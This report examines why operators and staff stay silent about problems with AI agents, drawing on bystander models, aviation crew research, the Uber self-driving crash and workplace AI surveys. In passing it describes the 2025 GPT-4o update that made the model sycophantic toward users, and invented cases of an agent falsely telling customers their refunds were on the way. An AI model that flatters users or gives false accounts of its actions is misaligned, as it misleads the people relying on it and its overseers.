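A lone observer would always report, because b is larger than c. With two or more, each would prefer that someone else do it. If everyone reasons alike, the only stable outcome is that each person reports with some probability. To find it, let s be the probability that a given person stays silent. Reporting yields b − c for certain. Staying silent yields b unless all the n − 1 others stay silent too, so it is worth b × (1 − s^(n−1)) on average. People are willing to leave the choice to chance only if the two are equal, which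 requires s^(n−1) = c/b, or s = (c/b)^(1/(n−1)). The chance that all n stay silent is s^n, so

P(nobody reports) = (c/b)^(n/(n−1))

If reporting costs a fifth of what it is worth to each observer (c/b = 0.2), the results are:

| Observers | Chance that a given person reports | Chance that nobody reports |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 4% |
| 5 | 33% | 13% |
| 10 | 16% | 17% |
| 100 | 1.6% | 20% |

Each person is less likely to report in a larger group, and *An experimental examination of the volunteer's dilemma* (Goeree, Holt and Smith, 2017) points out that, surprisingly, the extra people don't make up for it. Ten observers are about four times as likely as two to produce no report. As the group grows, the risk that nobody reports levels off at c/b, here 20%.

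Experiments give this well-known prediction limited support. In the laboratory experiment in *Yes, I'll do it* (2019), people played the game once, in groups of three to about 100. They did not become steadily less willing to volunteer as groups grew, and a higher cost discouraged them only in the smallest groups. *Procedurally Rational Volunteers* argues that the predicted rise in the chance that nobody volunteers lacks empirical support, and proposes a different model of how people choose. The 17% is therefore not a forecast for a team of ten engineers. Engineers can also talk to each other, which players in the game cannot do, and their reports may change nothing, whereas volunteering in the game always works.

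The model is still useful for showing why a company shouldn't assume that a problem thirty people can see will reach someone who can fix it. *Heterogeneous Groups Overcome the Diffusion of Responsibility Problem in the Volunteer’s Dilemma* describes a version in which one person loses less by acting than the others would, and the group relies on that person to act alone, whatever its size. A company could put someone in that position by making one engineer on each shift responsible for reporting odd agent behavior. Reporting should then be easier for that engineer because it is part of the job, and everyone would know who was responsible.

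Groups also stay quiet for reasons besides waiting for someone else to speak. Morrison, Wheeler-Smith and Kamdar studied 42 groups of engineers at a large chemical company and found that a group's shared beliefs about speaking up strongly predicted whether its members did. People can also treat their colleagues' silence as information. If nine people have seen a log entry and none has mentioned it, the tenth may reasonably conclude that it is harmless, or that mentioning it is dangerous.

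### Watching what people do

Most of the evidence on silence comes from asking people what they did or would do. Noort, Reader and Gillespie (2019), in *Walking the Plank*, watched them instead. Their first experiment had 129 participants, who thought they were taking part in a study of creativity. They thought up uses for a wooden plank and some blocks, then tested ideas that had supposedly come from an earlier participant. One idea was to lay the plank across two chairs as a bench. In the risky version, the instructions put the plank's maximum load at 45 kilograms, and a broken plank lay in the room. The research assistant then moved to sit on the bench, or asked the participant to. (The plank could actually hold at least 125 kilograms.)

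Of the 62 people in the risky version, 50 later gave answers that implied the plank would break. Of those 50, 29 (58%) had said nothing before someone sat on it. Four of the other 12 objected. In the version without a warning, 20% spoke up.

The 58% is uncertain because some of the 29 participants may not have been worried. The researchers identified who saw a risk by comparing body weight with each participant's estimate of what the plank could hold. A person can give a low estimate on a questionnaire without having made that comparison while the assistant was sitting down. The two later experiments, with 69 and 75 participants, asked about concern directly.

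In the second experiment, the assistant indicated to some participants that an objection would not be welcome. This made no statistically detectable difference to whether they spoke. A hostile response may still matter, because an experiment with 69 people could easily have missed a moderate effect, and a stranger's annoyance in a laboratory has much milder consequences than a manager's. In the third experiment, changing how risky the plank seemed did change how people behaved.

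People's reports about speaking up consistently failed to match what the researchers had observed, and this is the result that matters most for the rest of this research. In the first experiment, participants who agreed with statements such as "I pointed out problems when they appeared" were no more likely than other participants to have objected to the plank. Sherf's and Hao's meta-analyses rely heavily on self-reports like these. Their findings may still be right, but they are stronger evidence of how people see their own behavior than of what they do when something goes wrong.

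A larger experiment varied conditions that a company could change. In *Sounds of silence*, Noort, Reader and Gillespie (2021) describe how 404 participants, nearly all students, watched an assistant prepare to walk across a plank with a stated limit of 30 kilograms. The researchers varied how noticeable the hazard was, whether responsibility was clear or diffuse, and whether they encouraged or discouraged speaking up. *Sounds of silence* documents the design and the recorded speech, and a companion article analyzes the effects of these conditions.

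They also sorted what people said into five types: giving information about the hazard, asking about it, urging care, telling the assistant to stop, and only hinting at dislike of the idea. *Calculus of Voice* calls this hinting "softening" and considers it a common middle course between speaking and silence. An operator who asks "is it supposed to do that?" may feel they have raised a concern, while a busy manager hears a question, answers yes and moves on.

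## How rank suppresses warnings, and how warnings are dismissed

People are most tempted to hint at a problem instead of stating it when the listener outranks them. Even when they do give a warning, the recipient can end the discussion in a sentence, because the recipient usually has more power.

The best evidence on both problems comes from aviation. Researchers have questioned aircraft crews about their strict order of command for decades. After a crash, investigators often publish a transcript of what the pilots said in the last minutes, so researchers can also check what crews did. AI teams are less formal than cockpits, and an operator who keeps quiet about an agent rarely risks their own life. The rates from aviation therefore don't transfer, but the ways a warning weakens or goes unanswered probably do.

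### Who keeps quiet on an aircraft

In *Silence That May Kill*, Bienefeld and Grote (2012) surveyed 1,751 cockpit and cabin crew members at one European airline and found that they had stayed silent in about half of the situations in which they could have spoken up. *Speaking Up* (2017), a blog post, reproduces the figures by rank. Crew members estimated how often they had spoken up about safety-critical information, from 0 (never) to 100 (always). They also recalled a situation in which they had stayed silent and explained why, most giving more than one reason.

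| Rank | People | Average rate of speaking up | Most common reasons for silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captain | 261 | 87% | Damaging relationships (53%), harm to others (24%), conflict between safety and efficiency (21%) |
| First officer | 334 | 31% | Damaging relationships (43%), futility (33%), a negative label (29%) |
| Purser (chief flight attendant) | 307 | 28% | Conflict between safety and efficiency (70%), punishment (67%), time pressure (41%) |
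| Flight attendant | 849 | 58% | Punishment (81%), futility (51%), damaging relationships (42%) |

No captain mentioned punishment or futility, presumably because a captain can give an order. But flight attendants, who rank below pursers, spoke up about twice as often as pursers did, so silence doesn't increase steadily as rank falls. A flight attendant can take a worry to the purser, while the purser has to decide whether to interrupt the pilots with it. HuffPost describes the pursers' main concern as problems with efficiency or passenger comfort. If that explains their silence, the team lead in an AI deployment is in a similar position, because the lead hears the operators' worries and also answers for the schedule.

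The first officers' silence is more surprising, because they sit beside the captain and checking the captain's work is part of their job. They reported speaking up less than a third of the time. Only 23% mentioned punishment. Far more of them worried about their relationship with the captain, whom they would be sitting next to for hours.

These rates are rough because they rest on memory, and the plank experiments showed that people's accounts of speaking up can differ widely from what they do. Captains were probably reporting how often they correct their juniors, since Bienefeld and Grote define speaking up as going from lower to higher status and nobody on the aircraft outranks the captain. HuffPost misread the silence rate, reporting that at least 48% of crew members had kept quiet at least once. The survey found that crew members had, on average, kept quiet about 48% of the time, which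 is much more worrying.

### A warning that sounds like a remark

Junior pilots sometimes speak up about a problem without giving a clear warning. Ute Fischer, a communication researcher, studied their wording for NASA in *Cultural Variability in Crew Discourse*. Fischer gave eight written scenarios to 157 pilots from three US airlines. Captains read about a first officer's mistakes, and first officers read about the same mistakes made by a captain. In one scenario, the pilot flying the aircraft holds course toward a storm visible on the weather radar. Participants wrote exactly what they would say to get the pilot to avoid it.

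Fischer sorted the requests into six forms, from most to least direct. The operator's versions here are invented.

| Form | Pilot | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Command | "Turn 30° right." | "Pause the agent." |
| Shared obligation | "I think we need to deviate right about now." | "We need to pause it until we know why it deleted that file." |
| Suggestion | "Let's go around the weather." | "Let's take away its delete permission." |
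| Query | "Which direction would you like to deviate?" | "How would you like to handle the deletion?" |
| Preference | "I think it would be wise to turn left or right." | "I think it would be wise to restrict it." |
| Hint | "That return at 25 miles looks mean." | "That cleanup log looks odd." |

Captains used commands about three times as often as first officers, who used hints about three times as often as captains. When a first officer hints by saying that a storm on the radar looks mean, the captain has to work out that the first officer is worried, that the plane should change course, and that it should do so now. A captain who misses any of these can agree about the storm and keep flying toward it.

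First officers were more direct when the risk was higher. The three most direct forms made up 24% of their requests in low-risk scenarios and 47% in high-risk ones, though hints were still the most common single form. But they hinted more when the risk was high and the captain's mistake was also embarrassing. This is worrying for anyone supervising AI agents, because the most dangerous failures may also be the most embarrassing for whoever approved the agent.

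A separate comparison of 28 women with men of similar experience found that rank mattered but that men and women differed little, though women more often gave reasons for their direct requests.

Fischer's last study, however, found some support for hints. She asked 63 pilots to rate how effective different wordings would be, with captains judging requests from first officers and first officers judging requests from captains. Both groups rated hints as effective and commands as less so, even when the risk was high. They also rated statements of shared obligation well, and rated any request higher when it included a reason. But the pilots were reading at leisure, with the problem already described to them. A captain busy with a landing checklist might not notice the same hint.

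Fischer also recorded only what pilots would say first. A first officer who gets no reaction may become blunter, though her study didn't test this. An operator who hints in a chat message can also become blunter, but only if they notice that the hint failed. A first officer can easily see this from the aircraft's course, while an operator may wait days for a reply and never learn whether the team lead understood the message.

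### Power distance

Some people attribute this deference to national culture. The Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede used surveys to score countries on power distance, the degree to which people accept unequal power as normal or legitimate. One question was how often employees are afraid to disagree with their managers. *Speaking Up* repeats a popular claim that pilots from the highest-scoring countries were more than 2.5 times as likely to crash as pilots from the lowest-scoring ones. This is weak evidence about silence, because crash rates don't show what anyone in the cockpit said, and countries also differ in wealth, aircraft, airports and weather.

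Fischer gave her scenarios to 376 pilots in three European countries and found that captains and first officers differed less in how they worded requests than their American counterparts did. This was unexpected, because earlier attitude surveys had found a flatter hierarchy in American cockpits than in European ones. People who agree in a survey that juniors should question their seniors may still only hint when they have to do it themselves. A software company where everyone is on first-name terms could easily overestimate how directly its junior staff would speak up.

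For *International differences in employee silence motives* (2021), Knoll, Götz and colleagues surveyed 8,222 people in 33 countries about why they keep quiet at work. They distinguished four motives: fear, resignation, a wish to protect others, and self-interest. Power distance was related to people's motives, but the differences between countries did not necessarily fit cultural stereotypes.

Distinguishing fear from resignation is useful even within one company. Some operators keep quiet because they are afraid of a vice president. Others have concluded that decisions about the agent belong to people above them and that their own opinion won't count.

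### Crews that spoke and crashed anyway

Noort, Reader and Gillespie (2021), in *Safety voice and safety listening during aviation accidents*, tested whether silence could explain most accidents. They used cockpit transcripts from 172 accidents between 1962 and 2018, which killed 11,001 people. Research assistants read 14,128 remarks by captains, first officers and flight engineers and marked those that raised a hazard. They also recorded whether anyone responded within the next three remarks, and how.

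Crews raised a hazard in 170 of the 172 accidents. On average, about 14% of the remarks in a transcript raised one. Noort and colleagues conclude that one can't assume accidents come from silence, and that speaking up is not enough to prevent them.

The second half of that conclusion is secure, since the crews spoke and the aircraft crashed. The first half needs more caution, because an accident counted if anyone, including the captain, made a single remark. In one accident, the co-pilot said "lot of birds here" shortly before the aircraft hit them. The captain agreed, but it was too late to avoid them.

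A short calculation shows how little the figure of 170 says about silence. Suppose a crew has six chances to raise a concern and takes each with a probability of 0.52, the average rate in Bienefeld and Grote's survey. If the chances are independent, the probability that the crew speaks at least once is

1 − 0.48⁶ ≈ 0.988

That is 98.8%, the same as 170 out of 172. The number six is invented, and real chances to speak aren't independent, but crews could keep quiet about nearly half of their worries and still produce the result Noort and colleagues found. They accept that their data can't measure silence, because a transcript doesn't include concerns that people kept to themselves.

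The transcripts do record how people reacted, and most of the 1,090 responses were favorable. Of the 118 accidents the paper breaks down, 82 had only favorable responses, three had one poor response, and 33 had several. At least one hazard therefore got a poor response in 36 accidents, or 31%. The paper's discussion says crews often ignored or rejected concerns, which is fair for those 36 accidents but not for the majority.

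In 1974, the first officer of TWA flight 514 said, "I hate the altitude jumping around." The captain didn't respond, and the aircraft hit a mountain because it was flying too low. The first officer had given a hint of the kind Fischer describes, complaining about an annoying instrument without saying that perhaps nobody in the cockpit knew how high they were.

In accidents where crews responded badly to concerns, junior pilots also raised fewer of them afterwards, though the quality of listening explained only about 4.5% of the variation. A 50-point increase in the power distance score of the airline's home country, on a scale of roughly 0 to 100, was associated with about a one-third reduction in the odds that a junior's remark raised a hazard. Power distance had no detectable link to how well crews listened to juniors. That makes it harder to blame captains' poor listening for the silence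 of junior pilots in countries with high power distance, although juniors may still stay silent because they expect a bad reaction, without testing whether they would get one.

Noort and colleagues also report that crews listened less well to junior pilots than to captains, and that listening improved after about 1981, when airlines began training crews to challenge superiors and work as a team. The statistics they print for both results are inconsistent. The test value for the comparison between junior pilots and captains would normally correspond to a p-value of about 0.25, meaning that chance could easily produce such a difference, but the printed p-value is 0.002. Either result may be correct, but neither is strong evidence until someone recalculates it.

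The largest limitation is that every flight in the sample ended in an accident. There is usually no public transcript when a first officer speaks up, the captain listens, and the aircraft lands safely. Suppose speaking up prevents 99 accidents in 100. Researchers would see only the one crew that spoke up and still crashed, and might conclude that speaking up does nothing. Measuring how much it helps would require recordings of ordinary flights, which airlines keep confidential. A company that reviews only its serious AI incidents likewise misses the cases where a warning prevented one.

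### Replies that sound like listening

In *Safety Listening in High‐Risk Situations*, Pandolfo, Reader and Gillespie (2025) looked more closely at how listeners responded to warnings, using transcripts of 45 incidents: 15 with deaths, 15 with only damage to an aircraft, and 15 with neither, most of them near misses. They judged each response by whether the listener engaged with the content of the warning.

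Listeners could engage with a warning by acting on it, refusing it for a reason, asking a question or adding information. Refusal counts because people who raise concerns are sometimes wrong or ask for something impossible. After birds disabled both engines of US Airways flight 1549 in 2009, an air traffic controller offered the captain a runway. The captain answered that they were unable to reach it and might end up in the Hudson River, so the controller learned what the aircraft could no longer do. A team lead who tells an operator "it may delete those files, because we rebuild them every night" has also engaged with the warning, even if the operator wanted a different answer.

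Token listening means agreeing aloud and then carrying on as before. In one case, a controller told the pilot of a small Cessna to climb immediately to 4,000 feet. The pilot confirmed that he was climbing, but the controller could see on radar that he was descending, and the aircraft hit mountains. Pandolfo and colleagues found that token replies and open dismissal were both rare. Both may be more common in an office, where a manager can write "thanks, we'll look into it" and the operator can't see whether anyone does. The operator can only find out by checking whether the agent's permissions, instructions or tests have changed.

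A sincere reply can also fail to address the warning. In 2017, the crew of Air Canada flight 759 lined up to land in San Francisco on a taxiway where other aircraft were waiting. They told the controller that they saw lights on the runway and asked for confirmation that they could land. The controller confirmed it and correctly added that nobody else was on the runway, but the crew were looking at the taxiway, and nobody asked about the lights. The pilot of a waiting aircraft then said over the radio that the plane was heading for the taxiway, and the controller told the crew to abort the landing.

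In Providence, Rhode Island, in 1999, a controller also acted on a warning only after a second crew supported it. United flight 1448 got lost in thick fog after landing and stopped on a runway. Its crew repeatedly tried to explain where they were. The controller had no ground radar, believed they were somewhere else and told them not to talk. She had already cleared one aircraft to take off, and it passed close above them. When she cleared another, US Airways flight 2998, its crew refused to move until someone had worked out what was going on. She still insisted that the runway was clear, but she let them wait, and soon afterwards began asking the United crew the questions that established their position. The US Airways crew had no better information than she did, but they had the right to refuse, which is close to what stop authority gives an operator.

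These cases are more useful for describing good and bad replies than for proving what good replies achieve. Pandolfo and colleagues identified dismissive and token replies partly by what happened next, so it is unsurprising that such replies often preceded accidents. They had only radio traffic for the near misses, while most of the crash transcripts came from cockpit recorders, so a captain who ignored a first officer would appear only in the crash transcripts. Many of those transcripts also come from Noort and colleagues' collection, so the two studies are not independent.

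### Testers' doubts and good numbers

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. The case is unusually informative because OpenAI published its own account of the decision to release the update on May 2. It differs from the cases in this report in that GPT-4o was answering questions rather than acting as an agent, and the doubts came from expert testers rather than operators.

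According to that account, the new version did well in automated evaluations and in A/B tests, in which some users get the new version and others keep the old one. But some expert testers had said that the model's behavior felt slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing. None of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy either. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impressions and the favorable results, and it launched the new version, which it later called the wrong decision.

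The testers did speak up, but their comments were closer to a hint ("that return looks mean") than a command ("turn right"). They may have been vague because they didn't know what was bothering them, rather than out of deference. Either way, a feeling was weighed against precise figures.

The figures were weaker evidence against the testers than they looked, because people often like flattery. If users would rate a flattering model as highly as a good one, high ratings can't be used to tell the two apart, however many users take part. There were also options other than launching or holding back. Someone could have asked the testers for the conversations that had bothered them and looked for a pattern, which in Pandolfo's terms would have been questioning.

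The case probably looked less clear that week than it does in hindsight. OpenAI didn't say in its account how often testers have felt uneasy about a model that turned out fine. If that happens before most releases, a company that stopped each time would release very little. OpenAI promised to let concerns about behavior block a launch even when the numbers look good. That gives testers' impressions more weight, but someone still has to judge which ones should stop a release.

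### Uber's test cars before the 2018 crash

An older case shows that a specific warning can fail too. On March 13, 2018, Robbie Miller, an operations manager in Uber's self-driving car group, emailed a warning to executives and company lawyers. The news site The Information published it that December. Miller wrote that a car had been damaged nearly every other day in February, that the people who supervised the cars rarely lost their jobs for repeated violations, and that several of them appeared to lack proper vetting or training. He wanted Uber to run far fewer cars and to restore the second crew member it had cut from each car the previous autumn.

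Five days later, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's only operator had been looking at a phone.

Miller's email stated the problem directly rather than hinting at it, gave numbers and proposed remedies. But five days is very little time for a large company to act, so the email doesn't prove that the executives dismissed it. Better evidence about the organization comes from the November 2019 findings of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

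The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. It also found that Uber had assessed risks inadequately, supervised its operators ineffectively and done too little about their tendency to stop paying attention when the car was driving itself. It traced all three failings to an inadequate safety culture. The self-driving group had no safety division and no manager dedicated to assessing risk. Cameras filmed the operators, but managers rarely watched the recordings.

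So Miller wrote to several powerful people in a group where handling such a warning was nobody's main job. Each could reasonably have expected another to take it up, as in the volunteer's dilemma, but nobody outside the company can tell whether they thought this way. Cutting the crew to one person had also removed the only colleague who could have seen the operator looking at a phone and spoken up at the time. Managers still had the recordings, but those could help only if someone watched them.

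Miller's warning also only partly matches the causes of Herzberg's death. He wrote mainly about frequent damage and poor supervision. Investigators also found that the software never correctly identified Herzberg as a pedestrian and that its designers hadn't allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Acting on the email might have put a more attentive person, or a second person, in the car, but it would not have fixed the software.

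### From contractor to model vendor

A first officer with a concern can tell the person flying the aircraft. In an AI deployment, the person who sees the problem may be four handovers away from the people who can change the model. A contractor who rates conversations passes findings to an operator at the company that runs the agent. The operator tells a team lead, who tells the product owner, the manager who decides what the agent is for and what it may do. The product owner can contact the vendor that built the underlying model. Many deployments are simpler, and in a small software team one engineer may be operator, team lead and product owner.

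Warnings that depend on a messenger can easily fail, even over short distances. Flight Safety Foundation (2012) describes an Air Ontario flight that crashed just after takeoff from Dryden, Canada, in March 1989, killing 24 of the 69 people on board. Several passengers had noticed snow building up on the wings, as had the flight attendants and two of the airline's captains, who were traveling as passengers. Part of the inquiry examined why the flight attendants had been reluctant to tell the pilots, who were only a few meters away, that passengers were worried.

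A warning can be lost less dramatically in an AI deployment, because each person may pass on something accurate. In an invented but ordinary example, a customer-service agent sometimes tells people that their refund is on its way when the payment system has rejected it. A contractor finds this in 6 of 200 conversations.

| Handover | What gets passed on | What gets lost |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor to operator | Six ticks in a box marked "inaccurate answer" | All six errors are the same, and customers are waiting for money |
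| Operator to team lead | "Accuracy was 97% this week" | The conversations themselves |
| Team lead to product owner | "Accuracy is above our 95% target" | Any sign that someone was worried |
| Product owner to vendor | "The model sometimes gets account details wrong" | The instructions and tool records needed to reproduce the fault |

Contractors have trouble reporting a pattern mainly because the form has no box for one. They may also work for an outsourcing firm that is paid per conversation rated, so writing a long comment about refunds takes time away from paid work. They usually can't pause the agent or check whether a refund went through, so they may doubt their own finding.

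The operator can often check whether an agent is misleading customers, and may be able to pause it. But the operator also has to tell someone more senior, and can easily avoid saying it directly by reporting a weekly accuracy figure, such as 97%. That includes the problem without the operator having to accuse anyone. It is only a hint, though, because the team lead has to ask what the other 3% were.

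The team lead is in the same position as the purser. Raising the problem could delay the next release, and the product owner may have argued for using the agent. If the agent's score meets the target, the team lead has a respectable reason to say nothing. As with GPT-4o, a good average can outweigh a problem it was never designed to measure. For example, an agent that gets 97% of its answers right could still be wrong about every rejected refund.

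The product owner has the most useful powers in the chain, because they can withdraw the agent's access to refunds the same afternoon, without waiting for a better model. They may not do this if they think the vendor is at fault. The vendor may blame the instructions or payment software of the product owner's company, sometimes rightly. Privacy rules or contracts can prevent the product owner from sending the conversations that would show the cause. Yet only the vendor can see whether other customers have the same problem, so if a report stops at the product owner, every other company may have to discover the problem separately.

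If warnings go through four handovers and each person passes on four in five, about 41% (0.8⁴) reach the vendor. At the 52% average from the airline survey, about 7% would. Real losses would vary, since people probably pass on serious problems more often than odd ones, and those who have already seen a warning fail may push harder.

Some of this filtering is necessary. A vendor with thousands of customers can't read every box they tick, and a team lead who investigates a report and finds it mistaken saves everyone time. The damage comes from filtering that nobody decided on, as when the operator's spreadsheet turns six identical failures into a percentage.

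An answer has to come back through the same people. If the vendor corrects the fault, the product owner may read about it in a list of changes and see no reason to tell the team lead. By then the contractor may be rating conversations for a different company, with no way of knowing that the six ticks had any effect.

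## Why AI problems are especially hard to report

Fear, futility and rank can keep people quiet about any problem at work. Operators of AI agents face further pressures because many companies push staff to use them and because an agent usually acts in somebody's name. Surveys suggest that many workers keep quiet about AI, but the best-known ones don't compare it with other things people find hard to report.

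### How many workers say they keep quiet

WRITER, which sells AI agents, surveyed 1,200 executives and 1,200 employees between December 17, 2025 and January 25, 2026. HRreview's *Employees ‘stay silent’ over harmful AI errors at work* reports that 28% of employees had seen AI tools produce something dangerously wrong, unethical or biased at work. Three in ten didn't feel safe reporting harmful or unethical AI behavior inside the company, because they feared retaliation. Yet 90% of executives believed employees were comfortable raising concerns about AI.

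The last two figures conflict less than they seem to. If three in ten employees feel unsafe, up to seven in ten feel safe, so an executive who thinks staff are comfortable may be right about most of them. The executives and employees may also work for different companies. Still, an executive who hears mainly from people who feel safe has little reason to suspect that others don't.

The figures also don't show how many people saw harmful output and didn't report it. About 336 employees had seen harmful output and about 360 felt unsafe reporting it, but the two groups could overlap almost completely or not at all. If the two answers were unrelated, about 100 of the 1,200 employees would be in both groups, and some of them may have reported the problem anyway.

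HRreview describes the survey as covering the UK, but it also covered other countries. WRITER's press release lists the US, the UK, Ireland, the Benelux countries, France and Germany, while the download page for the full report, WRITER's *AI adoption in the enterprise* (2026), lists the US, the UK, France, Germany and Australia. The two sources also give different figures for the share of executives who doubt they could stop a harmful agent (35% and 23%), though these may come from different questions.

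The employees in the survey were not typical operators. WRITER's *Enterprise AI adoption in 2026* (2026) describes them as non-technical, so engineers who supervise coding agents are probably missing. Half of the employees were managers. Only 52% used agents, so some of the 28% may have been thinking of a chatbot's biased answer rather than something an agent did.

WRITER also benefits from publicity. Workplace Intelligence, the research firm that ran the survey, published a *Case Study* quoting a WRITER communications executive who credits an earlier survey with over 100 media hits in four weeks. This gives us reason to expect WRITER to promote the most dramatic numbers, though not to think anyone invented them.

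In October 2026, Movchan Agency published a poll of people who build AI. According to *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026), 82% had stayed quiet in an internal meeting about a safety, capability or accuracy concern because speaking up felt professionally risky, and 54% had done so more than once. When asked why, 42% said they feared that the industry would blacklist them, and 40% feared losing equity. Many AI companies pay their staff partly in shares that become theirs only after several years, so someone who loses the job early can lose a lot of money.

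An agency's poll on its own blog is weak evidence about AI workers in general. People who choose to answer questions about AI safety may worry about it more than their colleagues do, and 72% of these respondents said they would support a pause in AI capabilities. The question also combined several kinds of concern, so an engineer who said nothing about an exaggerated sales claim counts the same as one who said nothing about a dangerous test result.

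Even if the 82% figure is accurate, it is unremarkable, because the share was about as high (34 of 40) in interviews by Milliken and colleagues that weren't about AI. Most people who have worked for a few years can probably remember keeping quiet about something important. To find out whether AI problems are especially hard to report, researchers would have to ask the same workers about a fault in an AI agent and a comparable fault in, say, the payroll software.

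Interviews are more informative about the reasons. Alessia Vlasceanu, who led a study of AI engineers at the University of Manchester, found that the engineers knew and cared about AI's ethical risks. They described organizations where, as Vlasceanu puts it, "raising concerns costs you professionally". Interviews can't show how common such workplaces are, but the study comes from a university, not a company with something to sell, and the engineers' reasons resemble those in Movchan's poll.

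### Warnings that look like resistance

In WRITER's survey, 60% of executives said they plan to lay off employees who can't or won't use AI, and 77% said employees who refuse to become proficient with it have no prospect of promotion or a leadership role. The heaviest users were about three times as likely as slow adopters to have received both a promotion and a raise in the past year.

These figures don't measure whether people are punished for reporting faults. But a manager can easily mistake a fault report for reluctance to use AI. Suppose an operator in a finance department says that an agent has paid an invoice twice, and asks to make payments by hand until someone finds out why. A manager who has promised that the whole department will use the agent by June may think the operator just doesn't want to change. HRreview says WRITER's report warns that workers may keep quiet if they fear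 looking resistant to innovation.

WRITER's measure of resistance shows how easily the two get mixed up. Its release says 29% of employees admit to "sabotaging" their company's AI strategy, and its examples include refusing to use AI, using unapproved tools and entering company information into public ones. The finance operator, who has a good reason for refusing to use an agent, could count as a saboteur. So could an enthusiast who uses an unapproved tool because it is better than the one the company bought. In the same survey, 76% of executives called employee sabotage a serious threat to the company's future. An executive who believes that may treat complaints about agents with suspicion.

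Some of that suspicion has a basis. Angelo (2026) reports in *Gen Z workers are so fearful AI will take their job* that some employees admit to tampering with performance reviews to make AI look less effective. A manager who knows this could reasonably ask for evidence before believing a report. But if the manager insists on proof, an operator who has noticed one odd log entry will probably wait for more before reporting it.

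Asking for specifics is a better test of a report than asking for proof. A manager can check "The agent paid invoice 4471 twice on Tuesday" in a few minutes, whoever says it and whatever they think of AI, while "The agent can't be trusted" is much harder to check. Operators can usually supply specifics without knowing why the agent made the mistake.

The people who receive warnings are also under pressure. In WRITER's survey, 64% of CEOs feared losing their job if they failed to lead the company through the change to AI, and 75% of executives said their AI strategy was more for show than for guidance. A department head who reports to such an executive has little to gain from passing on bad news about an agent.

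Usage targets can also discourage operators from stopping an agent, even when they have the authority to do so and nobody objects. If a company measures how much its staff use agents, an operator who pauses one for two days to investigate a fault lowers the team's score, which would not include any harm the pause prevented.

### When a report is a confession

An agent often works with the permissions of the person who started it. If an engineer can delete a database, so can the agent, and the company's records may show the deletion under the engineer's name. The engineer may also have approved the command, perhaps without reading it carefully, as many people do. Reporting what the agent did would then require the engineer to admit their own part in it.

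Operators have some reason to expect the blame. In the experiment by Wiles and colleagues, managers held themselves far more accountable than the AI tool for documents they had supposedly drafted with it. Those managers had nothing at stake beyond the experiment, so an engineer whose agent has just taken a customer's website offline would probably worry more about blame.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. Elish argued in a 2019 article that when an automated system fails, the nearest human can absorb the blame despite having had little control over the system, and that this protects the system's reputation. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve had stuck open, but the control room light showed only that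 the system had sent the signal to close it. Many accounts still emphasized the operators' mistakes.

Elish's argument is about misplaced blame, though operators do make real mistakes. Someone who breaks company rules by letting an agent run unsupervised on a live database deserves some of the responsibility. Investigators can also blame both the operator and the organization, as the NTSB did after the Uber crash. But an operator deciding whether to report a problem can't know how a manager will divide the blame.

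The earlier formula can include this. For the engineer who thought the director had a 0.5 probability of acting, reporting had an expected benefit of 5 points and an expected loss of 3. Now suppose the engineer had approved the agent's edits. Reporting adds a 0.5 probability of a reprimand that costs 6 points, another expected loss of 3, and the total falls to

5 − 3 − 3 = −1

The engineer would now rather keep quiet, if silence were free. But someone may find the approval in the logs later, and a person who hid a mistake usually gets a worse penalty than one who admitted it. Let d be the probability of discovery and 10 points the penalty. Silence is then worth −10 × d, and reporting is the better choice if

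−1 > −10 × d, or d > 0.1

With these invented numbers, the engineer reports the error if the chance of discovery is more than one in ten. Reliable logs that somebody reads could encourage honest reports, provided that the company is more lenient with people who come forward. Removing the reprimand would restore the total to 2 and make reporting worthwhile even if nobody checks the logs. This is the argument for giving immunity to people who report their own errors.

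Many workers also have their own rule-breaking to hide. In Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on AI at work and in education*, almost half of employees admitted to using AI in ways that broke company policy. HRreview reports that 16% of the employees in WRITER's survey used AI systems their employer had explicitly banned, and that 40% of those employees said they were doing "whatever it takes" to finish their work. If a marketing employee's banned agent emails the wrong 5,000 customers, the employee can't explain what happened without admitting to using the agent.

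Even permitted use can be embarrassing. HRreview reports that in a survey of UK workers, a third avoided telling senior staff that they used AI, and users commonly feared looking less competent. Someone who has presented an agent's analysis as their own work has a strong reason to correct its errors quietly. The manager then sees only the corrected work, and the next person to use the agent gets the same errors.

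This probably means that companies receive the fewest problem reports about the agents they know least about. Punishing unapproved use more severely may reduce it, but also gives the remaining users more to lose by reporting a problem.

### Fear of being replaced

*Half of workers worry AI will still take their job* (Hale, 2026) covers a report that agent use rose 90% in a year. The wider public is also worried, and six in ten people in the UK thought AI would eliminate more jobs than it creates (King's College London, *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work*, 2026).

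These polls measure worry, not silence, and worry could make operators report more or less. An operator who fears replacement has a reason to report every fault, since each one is evidence that the company still needs people. In the formula, this fear raises B, the value the operator puts on getting a response. It may also lower p, the chance of getting one, if a manager suspects the operator's motive and ignores the report.

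Other effects favor silence. Being fired is a heavier penalty for operators who expect to struggle to find another job, so C goes up. Operators who expect layoffs may also not want to be known for having recently caused trouble. And an operator who carefully documents an agent's mistakes helps its developer fix them, which may mean the agent stops needing a supervisor sooner. Contracted raters are in the same position because they are paid to find errors.

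It isn't clear which of these effects is largest, and it probably differs between jobs. A senior engineer with other job offers can risk criticizing an agent, but a customer service worker whose department has already shrunk by half may not feel able to, even with better evidence.

### Contractors and customers

Contractors and the employees of a vendor's customers may have no recognized right to have the responsible company hear their concerns. A rater at an outsourcing firm may not know who at the AI developer is in charge of the agent. The rater also has little protection from a developer that finds the reports annoying if it can ask the firm to take someone off a project without giving a reason. Legal protection for contractors in such cases depends on where they work and what they report.

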